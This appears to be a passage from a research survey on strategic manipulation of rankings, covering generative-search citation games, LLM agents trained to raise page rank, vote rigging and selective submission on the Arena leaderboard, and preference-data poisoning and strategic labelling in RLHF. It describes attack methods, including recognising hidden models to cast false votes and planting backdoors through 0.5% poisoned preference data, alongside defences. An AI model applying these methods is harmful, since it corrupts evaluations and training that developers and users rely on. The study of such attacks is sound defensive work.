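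Stability is harder to guarantee when a search engine writes an answer and cites its sources. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) model this case in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*. Publishers want citations, and the engine favours pages close to its answer. But the answer depends partly on the pages, so a publisher who edits its page also changes the answer it is trying to match. They prove that the linear rule still gives a potential game if the answer draws on every publisher's page. This result can fail if the engine first selects only the most relevant pages, as many such systems do.

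In simulations with five publishers, giving the whole citation reward to the closest page almost never led to a stable state, while the linear and softmax rules always did when the answer used all five pages. Rewarding only the closest page still usually gave users more relevant answers and citations. However, it made answers less relevant when they were based only on the publishers' pages, without the engine's own knowledge.

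Madmon and colleagues had found the opposite in ordinary search, where a well-tuned softmax rule served users better in the long run than putting the closest page first. Their main simulations had two publishers and measured only the relevance of the top page. Whether instability harms users seems to depend on the system, so an operator would have to measure relevance as well as stability.

### Competitions between language models

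Language models can now edit pages to raise their rank. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to do this. Copies of a model first competed over many rounds, and the model was then trained to prefer the pages that came first to those that came last. The tests covered 50 queries, with five agents competing on each query for 30 rounds. The agents saw only the rankings, not the ranker's scores or method.

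The best trained agent came first in 60% of rounds against untrained agents based on different models and in 75% against untrained copies of its own model, where chance would give 20%. When the training pages came from one model's independent rewrites instead of a competition, the win rate against different models was only 29%. The agent therefore benefited from learning how its rivals respond as well as what the ranker ranks highly. The advantage depended on the model and the ranker. A trained version of Llama did no better than its strongest untrained rival, and the best agent's win rate fell to 27–29% on rankers it had not trained with.

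The trained agent's pages were clearly more relevant than its rivals' in the first round. The gap had narrowed by the last round, as the agents converged on similar, highly relevant pages and changed them less and less. This fits the theory for a single query with no penalty for editing, but the pages may not have reached an equilibrium, because an agent also stops when a better edit exists and it can't find it.

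## Language-model leaderboards and preference data

Developers of language models also compete in public rankings. Arena runs the best known, on a website that began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or a tie. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the company's value in October 2026 at $3.1 billion. Arena now also ranks models on alignment, including whether they falsely claim to have finished a task.

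Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes by maximum likelihood and counts a tie as half a win for each side. On its published scale, a language model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

Reward models use the same formula, fitted to labellers' choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer then trains a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

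According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this kind of reward learning behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The Borda count has two known weaknesses: voters can help their favourite by misranking its rivals, and a new candidate can change the order of the existing ones. *Leaderboard Hacking* tested whether model leaderboards share these weaknesses.

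### False votes

Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, but this gives limited protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. The study then simulated adding false votes to 1.7 million real ones.

| Change in place | False votes | Comparisons requested |
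|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column is much larger because the site picks the pairs, and this attacker votes only when the chosen model appears.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who votes on every pair, since votes between two other models also shift the fitted scores. With 20,000 comparisons, this raised the promoted models by about ten places on average, while voting only on pairs that included the promoted model raised them by about four. In one test, a model in 92nd place rose five places without appearing in any of the new comparisons. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes reduced the attacker's gain by about one place at most, but those votes enlarged the honest data by less than 7%. The main tests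 promoted models well down the list, so they provide little evidence about the contest for first place.

*Leaderboard Hacking* used a smaller data set, with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. With up to 10,000 false votes, one model rose 20 places and 23 models rose more than ten. The models that moved most easily had many rivals just above them. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. Arena's text leaderboard now has over 5 million votes, so gains of two or three places might take up to 100,000 false votes there.

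An attacker can even raise a model's rank with sincere votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can submit Hungarian prompts and vote for whichever answer is better. A filter for false votes would not detect this. In simulations, choosing the language of the prompts raised models by up to 15 places.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the simulation added copies of existing comparisons. Some languages had as few as 20 comparisons, so adding 10,000 could repeat each one 500 times, including any that a model won by luck. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since choosing prompts by broader traits, such as creativity or mathematics, still gave gains of up to 14 places.

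### Raising the cost of an attack

Without defences, the attack in the table would cost about $440, almost all of it for learning to recognise the model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* therefore judges defences by how much they add to this cost. If each account could request only 50 comparisons, moving from second to first would take 900 accounts. If repeated prompts were rejected, the attacker would have to prepare a new one for each of the 45,000 comparisons, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 in total. A developer promoting its own model could avoid much of that cost by giving the model's answers a hidden watermark.

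An operator can also look for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. An attacker can evade this check by voting according to the published ranking whenever the model they are targeting is not in the comparison. As a countermeasure, the study proposes publishing slightly altered scores, so that an attacker who relies on them copies the errors. Larger alterations expose more attackers but give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

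Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model when existing scores made it a clear underdog. Their strictest setting reduced the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven, but it would also discard honest votes for underdogs.

Both research groups warned the operator in 2024. Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and in January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. It said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. In November 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking* still listed bot detection among the defences in use, but reported no known protection against chosen prompts or strategically added models. The paper recommends verified accounts, limits on skipping comparisons, and equal weight for different groups of prompts. All the vote-rigging results come from simulations, so they don't show how well an attack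 would do against Arena's current defences.

### Selective submission by model makers

A developer can raise its ranking without casting a vote by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a small group of companies do this, with Meta, Google and Amazon among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *Leaderboard Hacking* notes that the extent of the problem is disputed and that Arena has published a response.

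Luck alone is unlikely to produce a 100-point gain. If ten scores follow a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Sampling error is that large after about 30 votes between evenly matched models, but falls to about 6 points after 3,000. Most of the simulated gain therefore probably comes from real differences between variants. If the developer releases the winning variant, it deserves that part of its score, although rivals without private testing had fewer chances to find a good variant.

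A developer who submits two identical copies of a model can gain places by luck alone. If each score has a sampling error of 6 points, the better copy scores about 3.5 points too high on average, which can raise it several places where models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that the standard Bradley-Terry ranking can reward developers for submitting identical copies, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

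*Leaderboard Hacking* also simulated adding copies of other companies' models. Ten copies of a well-chosen rival lifted one model from 19th place to fourth, though most gains were between one and seven places. Each copy again reused the original's results, so chance results counted eleven times, whereas real copies would collect new votes. A modified fit that gives more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight but raised the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81.

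### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes changed which of two versions of GPT-4 came first. On the same data, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* changed the winner by flipping three votes, deleting five or adding nine. Both search methods are approximate and may miss smaller sets, so these counts are upper limits on the minimum needed.

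Two votes can decide first place only if the leaders are almost tied. A model that plays 10,000 evenly matched comparisons will win 5,000, give or take about 50 by chance. The data therefore could not separate the two versions, and ranking one above the other does not show a real difference. When the *Unified Perturbation* study required the new order to hold beyond the models' confidence intervals, reordering them took 13 times as many changes on average.

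MT-bench, which uses prepared questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing the winner required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges may explain the difference. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave larger gaps between them.

Outsiders can't delete votes from Arena, but its operator can filter them out. In the two decisive votes, one GPT-4 version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and Min and colleagues' filter is designed to discard such upsets. A filter meant to prevent rigging could therefore change which model ranks first even when all the votes are honest.

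### A guarantee counted in votes

In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose publishing each claim that one model leads another together with the number of corrupted votes the claim can withstand. They calculate this number by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the supposed leader in every direct comparison between the two models. A bet of size λ multiplies the money by 1 + λ/2 after a win and by 1 − λ/2 after a loss. If the supposed leader is no better than its rival and all votes are genuine, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

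A forged win can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1 + λ/2. The number of forged votes the claim can survive is therefore the number of times the money can be divided by this factor without falling below 20. Changing a loss into a win has about twice the effect on the logarithm of the money, so the claim can survive about half as many changed votes.

Suppose A beats B by 600 votes to 400 and λ is 0.2. The gambler ends up with about 3.4 million units, and A's lead is guaranteed to withstand 126 forged votes or 60 changed ones. Tying the count would take 200 forged votes or 100 changed ones. The guarantee is lower because it also allows for chance, for readers who check the ranking at any time, and for attackers who watch the ranking and attack when the count is close.

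On 1.8 million Arena votes, the method certified the order of clearly separated models against about 2,000 forged votes. It could not certify that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it made claims about all pairs at once. Each guarantee uses only direct comparisons between the two models, so votes on other models can't inflate it. Random pairing also makes attacks harder, because an attacker who requests 20,000 comparisons among 129 models will see each pair only two or three times on average, far fewer than 2,000.

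### Poisoned preference data

False preferences can also change how a language model behaves. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a trigger. The experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

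*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that in another set of tests, PoisonBench, the effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share. Each doubling of the share therefore adds the same amount of damage, and halving it removes only that amount, so a filter that catches half of the false preferences may leave most of the damage in place. Some models also responded to variations of the trigger that were not in their training data.

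Other results suggest that attacks need much more data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies an attacker who adds preferences until the trained model follows a chosen policy (a rule for how to respond in each situation). For RLHF without regularisation, its bounds on the number of added preferences depend on the amount of honest data and the situations it covers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes, in its review of work on such attacks, that misleading RLHF may require adding a large set of preferences. The attacker it studies can only flip labels in a fixed data set.

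These findings are compatible if the attackers have different aims. Few honest preferences involve a rare trigger, so an attacker planting a backdoor has little data to outweigh. An attacker who wants to change ordinary answers has to outweigh all the honest preferences about them. The percentage of poisoned data therefore means little without knowing the attacker's aim.

### Labellers who misreport

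People who label preferences may have reasons to mislead. A labeller who wants shorter answers, for example, could exaggerate their dislike of long ones. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between k labellers. The developer first fixes a training method. Each labeller then judges n given pairs of answers, either truthfully or as someone with different preferences would. A labeller's payoff is how much they like the resulting policy.

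In one example, the developer chooses between two policies. Policy a is worth ½ to each of two labellers, while b is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second. If both labellers are honest, the developer picks a, which has the higher total. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike a feature that the second one values. The developer then believes that a is worth nothing to the first labeller, so the apparent totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b, and the developer picks b. The first labeller gains ¼ and the second loses ½.

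A method is strategyproof if honesty is a best reply for every labeller, whatever the others do. Everyone being honest is then a Nash equilibrium, and labellers don't need to guess how the others will behave. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic labeller can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad.

However, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Roughly, a strategyproof method must either always follow the same labeller or always choose between the same two options, and both can lead to poor results for the group.

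Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each relevant feature of the policy independently, and then using medians. Suppose three labellers would like an answer's length, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The first labeller can lower the average from 0.5 to 0.43 by reporting 0. But the first labeller can change the median, 0.4, only by reporting a number above 0.4, which would make answers even longer than the 0.2 they want.

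The method estimates each labeller's preferences, takes the median across labellers for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Because of estimation errors, honesty is only approximately optimal. With d features and n labels per person, the most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of labels per person roughly halves it. The limit also depends on how well those labels cover every policy the developer might choose, since a lie could cause any of them to be chosen.

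The loss of quality is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the labels cover the best policy. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant when the number of labellers doubles, each person must label four times as many pairs, or eight times as many in total. The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows. If 60% of people want a value of 0 and 40% want 1, the median stays at 0 and the average at 0.4, however many people the developer asks.

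Other models of labelling reach different conclusions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that labellers in ordinary RLHF with noisy labels typically gain by overstating the strength of their preferences, and that overstating them more always helps. No report is therefore a best reply, so the game has no equilibrium unless something limits the reports. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), lying can help, but the method limits how much a group can gain from it in equilibrium. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) treats labelling as a repeated game and aims to use workers' future influence or payment to reward honesty.

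### Comparison with the formal games

Vote rigging on Arena most resembles the 2024 model of Ma and colleagues, because the attacker adds votes while honest ones are still arriving. The main difference is that Arena chooses which models to pair.

| Setting | Who moves first | What the other side sees | How it can change the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote rigging | Operator, by fixing the ranking rule | Published scores and sometimes past votes | Adds votes |
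| Selective submission | Operator, by fixing the rule | Scores of its own private variants | Adds or withholds models |
| Poisoned preferences | Attacker, before training | The finished model | Adds or flips preferences before training |
| Strategic labelling | Developer, by fixing the training method | The method and the assigned pairs | Chooses its own labels |

The table omits the deletion tests because they have no players. They most resemble the 2021 and 2022 models, in which the attacker may remove votes, but they only measure how close the ranking is to changing.

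None of the measured attacks is an equilibrium outcome. In the rigging simulations, the attacker had a fixed supply of votes and didn't weigh their cost against the benefit of a higher place. The operator usually kept the same rule throughout, and where researchers added a defence, they chose its settings by hand. Arena's decision to add logins and reCAPTCHA tests suggests that its earlier defences were not its best reply once it knew about the attacks. The median method does have an approximate equilibrium in which all labellers are honest, but the theorem assumes that labellers know what they want and understand the method, which may not be true of real labellers.
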